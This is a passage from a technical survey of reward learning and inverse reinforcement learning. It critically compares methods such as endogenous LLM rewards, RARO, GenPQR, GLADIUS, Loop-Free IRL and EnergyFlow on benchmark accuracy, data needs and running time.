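Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward scores the better of two answers to the same prompt higher. Its accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four reward models trained on preferences and 64.6 per cent for the best other method that needed no training. On the hardest pairs, however, its accuracy was 49.4 per cent, about the same as guessing.

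They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using rewards from a frozen copy of itself, so reward and policy learning did not alternate. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. In the one example they print, the original model derives the right equation and writes Python code to solve it, but then states the wrong result for the code. The trained model gives a short, clear solution. They did not compare this training with training on an uninformative reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better mathematics and how much from tidier answers.

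The scores in these tests differed from the totals in the formula above because the researchers gave later tokens less weight. The value terms no longer cancel when the weights differ, so the results depend in part on the arbitrary level of the logits. In the training experiment, each token had 95 per cent of the weight of the one before, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95 per cent of the total weight. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and a mathematical solution usually ends with its result, so the result of a long solution received little weight.

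The theory also guarantees little for long answers. Suppose a person prefers one of two answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their true total rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the probability computed from the endogenous reward differs from this one by at most Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any text. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002.

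### Does the reward only repeat the likelihood?

One objection is that this reward contains nothing new, because it ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them, as the log-policy reward does. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes the endogenous reward as equivalent in form to the log-probability of a token.

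The objection applies to training as well. The endogenous reward is the one for which the model's current policy is already the softmax optimum, so training on it with the usual entropy bonus would change nothing. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the model's most likely answer. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. Under an undiscounted reward, the best policy then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, which sharpens the preferences the model already had. With β = 1, the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" in the example rise from 13:1 to about 170:1.

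Li, Xu and colleagues reply that sharpening can still produce a better policy. In ordinary fine-tuning, one odd token can lead the model into unfamiliar text, where further mistakes become more likely. They prove that the loss relative to the demonstrator is at most on the order of H²ε for the fine-tuned model and Hε for a model that fully optimises the endogenous reward. These are upper limits, so the second model won't necessarily do better in a particular case. They also show that repeating the process gains nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward.

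Li, Xu and colleagues also reply that a prompt can change what the likelihood measures. The reward picked the preferred answer in 76.9 per cent of academic pairs when the model was instructed to judge as an academic, but in 30.4 per cent of the same pairs when the instructions were suited to entertainment. A developer can also ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, which they treat as a special case of their formula. This method was worse than the endogenous reward on RM-Bench overall but better on the hardest pairs, where it scored 57.8 per cent. The probability of "Yes" can evidently contain information that the probability of the answer does not.

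Given these replies, likelihood is a reasonable reward where the model's most probable answers tend to be good. Where the model is confidently wrong, sharpening increases its confidence in the wrong answer. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that match patterns in its training data, though they did not measure how often this happens. They suggest occasional correction from people or fixed rules.

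### Short answers and a reward from two checkpoints

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a simpler way for a model to exploit its own likelihood, which is to stop early. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra token can never raise the sum of log-probabilities that the model learns to maximise.

Four pretrained models were fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations, and each was then trained further with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the models' responses from before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of instructions. When the reward was the plain log-probability, the further-trained models won between 40 and 51 per cent of comparisons, so the extra training mostly made them worse.

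Their remedy subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

A token now gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. Long answers are no longer automatically penalised, and win rates rose to between 55 and 67 per cent. A much earlier checkpoint gave noisier rewards, and a much later one left too little difference to learn from. In a separate test, keeping the value terms in the reward lowered win rates by 2 to 9 points. Those terms should not affect the best policy, but they make the training signal noisier.

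In one example, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation of overtime pay. The reward fell at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. A single edited answer is weak evidence that the method locates errors in general.

Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability partly answers the objection about likelihood, because the reward then measures what the demonstrations changed rather than overall likelihood. But this makes the reward a log density ratio between two policies, like the rewards from methods with a fixed baseline. Anything the model had fully learned by the halfway point gets no reward, however much the demonstrator valued it. Each reward was used to train only the model it came from, so these tests also do not show whether it would help another model.

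### Learning who wrote the answer

Sun and van der Schaar had obtained a similar ratio with an explicit classifier. The obvious approach is to train a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own answers and use its log-odds as the reward. They warn that this classifier may learn to distinguish who wrote the answers rather than how good they are. For example, if GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a small model wrote the other answers, the classifier can tell them apart by their favourite verbs and formatting. A model trained on this reward could then increase it by copying GPT-4's formatting.

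They therefore trained the classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from those of the same model before fine-tuning. The two models are similar in most ways, so more of the difference between their answers should come from the demonstrations. They trained the classifier once, rather than alternating between training it and training a policy. An ideal classifier's log-odds would equal the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the answer, which a developer can calculate without a classifier. A real classifier may generalise differently from that ratio.

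In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, GPT-2 learned to give harmless answers, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to give helpful ones. The fine-tuned model generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward classifier picked one. It picked better answers than classifiers trained directly on the demonstrations. GPT-4 judged its choices against two alternatives, with the following results.

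| Task | Alternative | Classifier won | Tie | Classifier lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | One answer from the fine-tuned model | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmless | Choice by a reward trained on preferences | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpful | One answer from the fine-tuned model | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpful | Choice by a reward trained on preferences | 32% | 30% | 38% |

The classifier did about as well as a reward trained on human preferences, without needing any preference data. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. The classifier also chose only among answers from the fine-tuned model that had supplied its positive examples.

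Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea earlier, during pretraining, in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They pretrain a reward model to measure the difference between policies, so that its score can guide training towards any target policy a developer chooses.

### Adversarial rewards for reasoning

Demonstrations of difficult tasks often contain an answer but not the reasoning behind it. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through a huge number of reasoning texts, so the likelihood of the answer is a sum over all of them. Adversarial methods avoid this sum by training a classifier on text sampled from the model.

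*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies AIRL's discriminator to steps of reasoning. The state is the question and the steps so far, and the action is the next step. The discriminator separates steps in reference solutions from steps in the model's current solutions, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, which also receives a reward for a correct final answer.

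The reference solutions in their main experiments came from the model itself, after a check had confirmed the final answers. This changes what the reward means. If the references are simply the current model's correct solutions, Bayes' rule makes the ideal log-odds for a step

ln [P(correct | steps so far and this step) / P(correct | steps so far)]

A step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8 receives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward therefore estimates progress towards passing the check and gives little information about an independent expert's preferences. In practice, the references also include solutions from earlier versions of the model, so the formula is approximate.

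Training on 160,000 questions raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 48.9 to 57.5 per cent on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. An equal mixture of the two rewards worked better than either alone. Jin and colleagues also tested the reward on other models' answers, which the work on endogenous rewards and checkpoints did not do in training. Four models each wrote 64 solutions to problems from three mathematics benchmarks, and the reward helped to select the final answer. It beat a reward model trained on labelled steps by 2.4 per cent on average and one derived from outcome labels by 1.4 per cent. It also improved three search methods. These results are good evidence that the reward recognises promising steps in other models' solutions, at least in mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check.

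*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that trains a language model using only questions and expert answers, with no answer checker. A critic receives an expert answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both earn a partial reward for a tie. One language model plays both roles and learns them together.

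The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the same answers and with a likelihood reward, which measures the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer after its own reasoning. In Countdown, the model must combine four integers to make 24, while DeepMath covers general mathematics. For poetry, GPT-5 judged the model's poems against those by experts. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Likelihood reward | RARO | Training with an answer check |
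|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion, wins | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | not available |

The likelihood reward helped on DeepMath but barely changed accuracy on Countdown from its starting 2.0 per cent. Cai and colleagues suspect that the original model's reasoning was too poor for its probabilities to be informative. On Countdown, RARO did almost as well as training with an answer check. On DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding one, it trailed by almost 9 points.

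RARO's policy exploits any weakness in the critic, and its stability depends on several safeguards. With all of them in place, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath was 41.3 per cent. It fell to 36.9 per cent when the critic was given one answer at a time, because such a critic can only guess once the policy resembles the expert. Accuracy was 38.6 per cent without the tie option and 35.4 per cent without the store of old answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting earlier ones. The latter result was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

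After training, using the critic to choose among 16 of the model's own answers in a knockout tournament raised DeepMath accuracy to 53.6 per cent for the smallest model. However, the critic compares two answers at a time and does not give each step or answer a reward that an analyst could inspect. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable critic as future work.

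## Measured comparisons of accuracy, data and running time

Developers usually compare a new method with the most similar existing ones, but a few recent experiments test methods from several families on the same task. Some compare the learned reward with the true one. Others measure only how well a policy performs, which can hide large errors in the reward.

### Five actions and a known anchor

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports the widest test of reward accuracy. The test uses the same simulated environment as the tests that compared GenPQR only with DeepPQR, with five actions and 1,000 trajectories of ten steps. The researchers ran each method with 100 random seeds and compared its estimated reward with the true reward in new states. The last column gives running time relative to the first row.

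| Method | Source of the policy estimate | Mean squared error | Correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, neural network | Behaviour cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| GenPQR, neural network | AIRL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5.6 |
| DeepPQR | AIRL | 0.79 | 0.69 | 8.1 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | Behaviour cloning | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | AIRL | 1.07 | 0.41 | 5.1 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Its own | 1.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
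| AIRL's state reward | AIRL | 2.17 | −0.01 | 5.0 |
| Log-policy reward | AIRL | 3.40 | 0.37 | 5.0 |

The design favours GenPQR and DeepPQR because the true reward depends on the action and is exactly zero for the anchor action, and only these two methods make full use of that fact. AIRL's reward network takes only the state as input. A reward that depends only on the state and is zero for the anchor action in every state must be zero everywhere, so AIRL could not have recovered the true reward however well it was trained. Maximum-entropy IRL was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers scored its estimate of Q, which includes the value of future states, as if it were a reward.

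The error of 3.40 for the log-policy reward is also hard to compare with the others. Log-probabilities are never positive, and here they averaged −1.6 over the expert's actions, while the anchor's true reward is zero. Much of the error may therefore come from the level of the reward, as in the two-state example. But GenPQR reached an error of 0.63 from the same AIRL policy estimate, so the whole improvement came from the second stage's normalisation and regressions.

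The policy estimates differed in quality. On held-out data, the average negative log-probability of the expert's action was 1.546 for behaviour cloning and 1.608 for AIRL. Guessing uniformly among five actions would score ln 5, or 1.609, so by this measure AIRL's policy was no better than guessing. An overconfident estimate can rank actions fairly well and still score badly, which may explain how GenPQR got a correlation of 0.72 with AIRL's policy. DeepPQR used only the AIRL policy in this comparison, so part of GenPQR's lead in the table comes from a better classifier.

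Even the cloned policy was only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that the simulated expert chose almost at random. Such an expert supplies many examples of every action. A more decisive expert would take some actions rarely, and GenPQR's error bound grows when actions are rare.

Most of the difference in running time also comes from the policy estimate. Training AIRL took about five times as long as running all of GenPQR with behaviour cloning. After the policy estimate, DeepPQR needed another 3.0 units of time for its regressions, and GenPQR needed about 0.5.

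### The bus-engine problem

Kang and colleagues also compared the estimated reward with the true reward in their simulated version of Rust's bus problem. The next table gives the average error as a percentage of the true reward, over the states and actions in held-out expert data. Each trajectory covers 100 periods, and they used 80 per cent of the trajectories for training.

| Method | 50 trajectories | 1,000 trajectories | 5,000 trajectories |
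|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ | 4.92 | 1.55 | out of memory |
| Behaviour cloning | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |

The first two methods used the exact transition probabilities and the fact that the reward was linear in mileage. SAmQ, a later method by Geng and colleagues, groups similar states together before solving for their values. GLADIUS matched or beat all of them without a transition model or a formula for the reward.

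GLADIUS surprisingly beat the nested method despite having less information, partly because of how accuracy was measured. Engines start at mileage 1 and return there after each replacement, so 71 per cent of the maintenance decisions in the test data for 1,000 trajectories occurred at mileage 1. GLADIUS was almost exact there, while the nested method was off by 1.2 per cent. At mileage 10, which never occurred in the test data, the nested method was still off by 1.2 per cent and GLADIUS by 6.4 per cent. The nested method extrapolates better because it uses the correct linear formula, so it is more accurate for an analyst who wants to know what would happen if the operator had to keep engines longer.

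With 100 times as many trajectories, the nested method's error fell ninefold, close to the roughly tenfold drop expected in sampling error. GLADIUS's error fell almost 30-fold, so something else must have improved too, perhaps how fully the network had trained.

Behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn had large errors because neither uses the anchor's known reward. GenPQR could use the anchor to turn the cloned policy from this test into a reward. Kang and colleagues did not test GenPQR, and the GenPQR experiments did not include GLADIUS, so we do not know which of the two methods is more accurate on the same data.

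Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant variables to the state, using 1,000 trajectories throughout. With two extra variables, the errors were 1.24 per cent for GLADIUS and 1.79 per cent for SAmQ. With five, they were 2.51 and 2.77 per cent, a difference smaller than the standard error. There are no SAmQ results for larger problems. GLADIUS's error rose to 6.07 per cent with 20 extra variables and 11.35 per cent with 100, while IQ-Learn's rose to 321 per cent and behaviour cloning's to 289 per cent.

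This is good evidence that GLADIUS can work when there are too many states to list in a table. But the extra variables were random draws that affected neither the reward nor the mileage. The test therefore measures how well a method ignores noise, and a reward that depends on 100 variables could be much harder to learn.

### When policies and rewards disagree

The same researchers tested GLADIUS, IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning on three standard control tasks and scored only the policies. All three methods matched the expert perfectly from a single demonstration on Cartpole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart. On a simulated lunar lander with 15 demonstrations, behaviour cloning earned 107.4 per cent of the expert's average score, IQ-Learn 106.5 per cent and GLADIUS 106.1 per cent. These gaps are much smaller than the standard deviation between episodes, which was at least 10 points.

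An imitation test like this could not have revealed IQ-Learn's errors in the bus problem, because the level of Q does not affect the policy. The methods' scores did differ on the lunar lander with one demonstration, where GLADIUS scored 107 per cent, behaviour cloning 103 and IQ-Learn 84. These scores reflect how well each method generalises from little data and do not measure the accuracy of its reward.

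A reward can also look accurate and still train a poor policy. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards behind language models trained with reinforcement learning, warns that a reconstructed reward may match the original on average but differ where it most influences training. The researchers therefore trained new models on their reconstructed rewards, and these models recovered 96 to 99 per cent of the improvement from the original training, as measured by the original reward. This check requires the original reward, so an analyst with only demonstrations cannot run it.

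### Mazes and robot manipulation

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* compares its method with eight others on six tasks with continuous actions. Three tasks are mazes of increasing size. The other three are Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm completes four subtasks; Adroit Pen, where a robot hand turns a pen; and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The other methods include IQ-Learn, AIRL, ValueDICE, maximum-likelihood IRL and two adversarial methods, DRAIL and DIFO, that use a diffusion model in the discriminator.

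The researchers evaluated the learned reward directly by its correlation with the true reward. They also recorded training time, which for Loop-Free IRL includes training the diffusion model. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Correlation, Loop-Free | Correlation, best rival | Hours, Loop-Free | Hours, fastest rival | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 3.2 |
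| Medium maze | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 2.65 | 2.5 |
| Large maze | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 3.05 | 1.7 |
| Franka Kitchen | 19 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 3.33 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | 200 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| Adroit Pen | 200 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 3.79 | 2.2 |

Loop-Free IRL had the highest correlation on every task except Push-T, where DIFO was clearly better. Its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards, was below DRAIL's on the medium maze (0.82 against 0.84) and the highest on the other five tasks. Some of its leads are very small, such as 0.01 on Adroit Pen. Shaping affects both measures, so a method with a lower correlation may have learned a reward that explains the expert equally well.

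The researchers claim a two- to threefold speed-up in most settings, and the measured ratios range from 1.7 to 3.2. With a pretrained diffusion model, they range from 2.1 to 4.9. The speed-up comes from training each component once. Working offline does not explain it, because three competing offline methods took between 3.1 and 5.9 hours on the small maze, longer than AIRL took with interaction.

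The timing comparison favors Loop-Free IRL in two ways. First, every method processed the same number of steps, even if it needed fewer, so the ratios do not show how long each method takes to reach a given accuracy. Second, Loop-Free IRL produces only a reward, while AIRL and most of the other methods also produce a policy. The reported hours do not appear to include training a policy on the finished reward.

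For the mazes and the kitchen, the researchers also trained new policies on the learned rewards. Loop-Free IRL's results were the best or close to it in most settings. Its policies reached the goal in 98 per cent of attempts in the small maze, but in only 39 per cent in the medium maze and 31 per cent in the large one. Yet the correlation was slightly higher in the large maze than in the small one. The low success rate in the large maze may be due to policy training rather than the reward, since a large maze requires more exploration.

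On Push-T and Adroit Pen, the researchers instead checked whether each reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones. This is a coarse measure of the reward, since a reward can pass by scoring highly any feature that good trajectories share. Even so, one offline maximum-likelihood method classified only 43 per cent of the Push-T trajectories correctly, which is worse than guessing.

AIRL's average correlation across the six tasks was 0.66, while in the GenPQR experiment it was −0.01. The tasks probably explain the difference. Success in the maze and kitchen tasks depends mainly on reaching a particular state, which a state-only reward can represent, but the reward in the GenPQR experiment was designed to depend on the action. We therefore can't infer much from a method's rank in one of these tables about how it would perform on tasks with another kind of reward.

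### Energy functions and cloned robot policies

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnergyFlow, which is closely related to Loop-Free IRL. A single network assigns an energy to each state and action, with lower energy for actions the expert prefers. The slope of this energy with respect to the action gives the score that a diffusion policy needs to generate actions. Taking the slope of a single function rules out circular preferences (a over b, b over c and c over a), which can arise when a network outputs the score directly. If the score is wrong by at most η, the estimated preference between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them.

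The main tests measured policies on ten simulated manipulation tasks, five from RoboMimic and five from Meta-World. EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts on RoboMimic and 92.5 per cent on Meta-World. Diffusion Policy, a pure behaviour cloning method, reached 91.2 and 90.7 per cent. IQ-Learn reached 69.8 and 68.9 per cent, and two other inverse reinforcement learning methods did worse. A strong cloning method can thus far outperform some methods that learn a reward when the aim is only to reproduce a skill.

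Ji and colleagues tested the reward by training new policies with it for 200,000 steps on two of the RoboMimic tasks. Training on the raw energy plateaued early, so they subtracted each state's average energy over 16 random actions. Policies trained on this centred reward did almost as well as policies trained on a detailed reward based on the true task. Adding a signal for completing the task gave the best results, but an analyst who has only demonstrations may not have one.

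The centred energy is still an estimate of Q minus a number for each state, so it includes the value of future states. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks actions only within a state, and that the unknown number may change which policy is best over several steps. If they had subtracted V instead of the average over random actions, the result would have been the log-policy reward, apart from its scale. The experiment therefore supports using the energy to guide training in the same environment, but gives no reason to expect correct forecasts after the transition probabilities change.

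As with Loop-Free IRL, the noise level in the diffusion model affected performance. On one task, policies succeeded in 95.3 per cent of attempts when Ji and colleagues computed the reward at a low noise level, and in 78.4 per cent when the noise-level setting was a hundred times higher.

### Other recent comparisons

Three comparisons from 2025 evaluate only policies, and their results for behaviour cloning conflict. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) compares a single-loop maximum-likelihood method with f-IRL, IQ-Learn, GAIL and behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning did poorly with limited data, and IQ-Learn's training was unstable, possibly because its approximation of Q was imprecise. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) tests offline methods on four simulated robots with one or ten demonstrations, and scores them by the returns of the policies they produce.

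*TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from trajectories that someone has ranked by quality, then trains a policy offline. It beat behaviour cloning and two other offline methods on simulated walking robots. On a set of robot-hand tasks, cloning did best, whichever of three algorithms the researchers used to train the policy. The weak results there may therefore come from the difficulty of offline policy training, in which case even an accurate reward would have produced a poor policy.

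Researchers who had developed one of the competing methods ran each comparison above. They chose the tasks and usually tuned their own method most carefully. Orsini and colleagues' study of half a million agents is more neutral, but it covers only adversarial imitation and includes no evaluation of the learned rewards.

### The families side by side

The next table lists the requirements and weaknesses of each family. "Interaction" refers only to the interaction needed to learn the reward. Training a new policy afterwards may require more.

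| Family | Data | Interaction | What picks the reward | Actions | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIRL, CSI, RCAL | Demonstrations, preferably with other transitions | None | State features, classifier design or sparsity | Finite | For SCIRL and CSI, expert nearly optimal under the learned reward | Invented consequences or penalties for unseen actions |
| DeepPQR, GenPQR | Demonstrations that cover all actions | None | Known anchor, or for GenPQR a known average | Finite; continuous in principle for GenPQR | Bounded reward error under the softmax model | False normalisation, rare actions |
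| GLADIUS | Demonstrations that include the anchor | None | Known anchor | Finite | Convergence to the true Q with a rich enough network | Extrapolation to rare states |
| IQ-Learn | Demonstrations | Optional | Penalty on large rewards | Finite or continuous | Best solution found when Q is a table | Wrong reward level, even with unlimited data |
| Loop-Free IRL | Demonstrations and baseline data | None | Preference for small rewards, zero value at the end | Continuous | Q up to one number per state, if the score is exact | Wrong level between states |
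| Relative entropy and logistic-regression IRL | Demonstrations and baseline data | None once the baseline data exist | Baseline, with linear or state-only rewards | Finite or continuous | For the logistic method, reward up to a constant if its model holds | Little overlap, unsuitable baseline |
| GAIL | Few demonstrations | Heavy | Nothing | Finite or continuous | Learner matches the expert at the exact solution | Reward becomes flat |
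| AIRL, ERIL | Few demonstrations | Heavy | State-only reward | Finite or continuous | Reward up to a constant under strict conditions | Action-dependent rewards, random transitions |
| Language-model logits | Demonstration text | None | Arbitrary level of the logits | Tokens | Correct comparison of complete answers to one prompt, if the model matches the demonstrator | Confident errors in the model |

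### A fixed log with a known anchor

For records such as purchases or job choices, where nobody can experiment and one option has a known reward, GenPQR and GLADIUS fit best.

GenPQR is easier to start with because an analyst can check the classifier on held-out choices before estimating any values, and can reuse it to see how the reward changes under a different anchor. GLADIUS is a good alternative if GenPQR's repeated regressions do not converge. If both methods run without trouble, a large difference between their rewards suggests that at least one has estimated the values badly.

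The older economic methods remain competitive when the state has only a few variables and there is good reason to trust a simple formula for the reward. In the bus problem they extrapolated better to high mileage, though they used the true transition probabilities. For estimating an average rather than individual rewards, the method of van der Laan and colleagues also provides a confidence interval.

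### A simulator and few demonstrations

A simulator lets the learner practise in states missing from the demonstrations, which makes adversarial methods practical. Behaviour cloning is still worth trying first when the demonstrations are complete trajectories and transitions are nearly deterministic.

If only the policy is needed, discriminator-actor-critic is a better choice than GAIL when interaction with the environment is limited. For a task as hard as Humanoid with a single demonstration, PIRO or Zeng and Garcia's single-loop method is safer.

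If the reward matters too, AIRL with a state-only reward is suitable when the goal is to reach certain states and transitions are close to deterministic. It is a poor choice when the reward also depends on the action, as the GenPQR experiment showed. In that case, a simulator could instead supply extra transitions for an anchor action that the expert rarely chose. GenPQR's regression can use them because it needs only states, actions and next states, but the classifier still needs enough of the expert's own choices.

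### Continuous control

The manipulation results favour either EnergyFlow or a diffusion policy trained by cloning for a robot that only has to repeat a demonstrated skill. EnergyFlow's centred reward can also guide further training in the same environment.

Loop-Free IRL is the strongest tested option for estimating a reward offline, given data from a suitable baseline policy. Its reward is more reliable for comparing nearby actions than for comparing distant states. GenPQR with a conditional density would make the normalisation explicit, but all its reported experiments used 5 to 40 discrete actions.

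Few results show whether a continuous-control reward still works after the robot or its surroundings change. The GenPQR, GLADIUS and Loop-Free comparisons all tested rewards under the original transition probabilities. The clearest evidence remains AIRL's experiment with the disabled ant.
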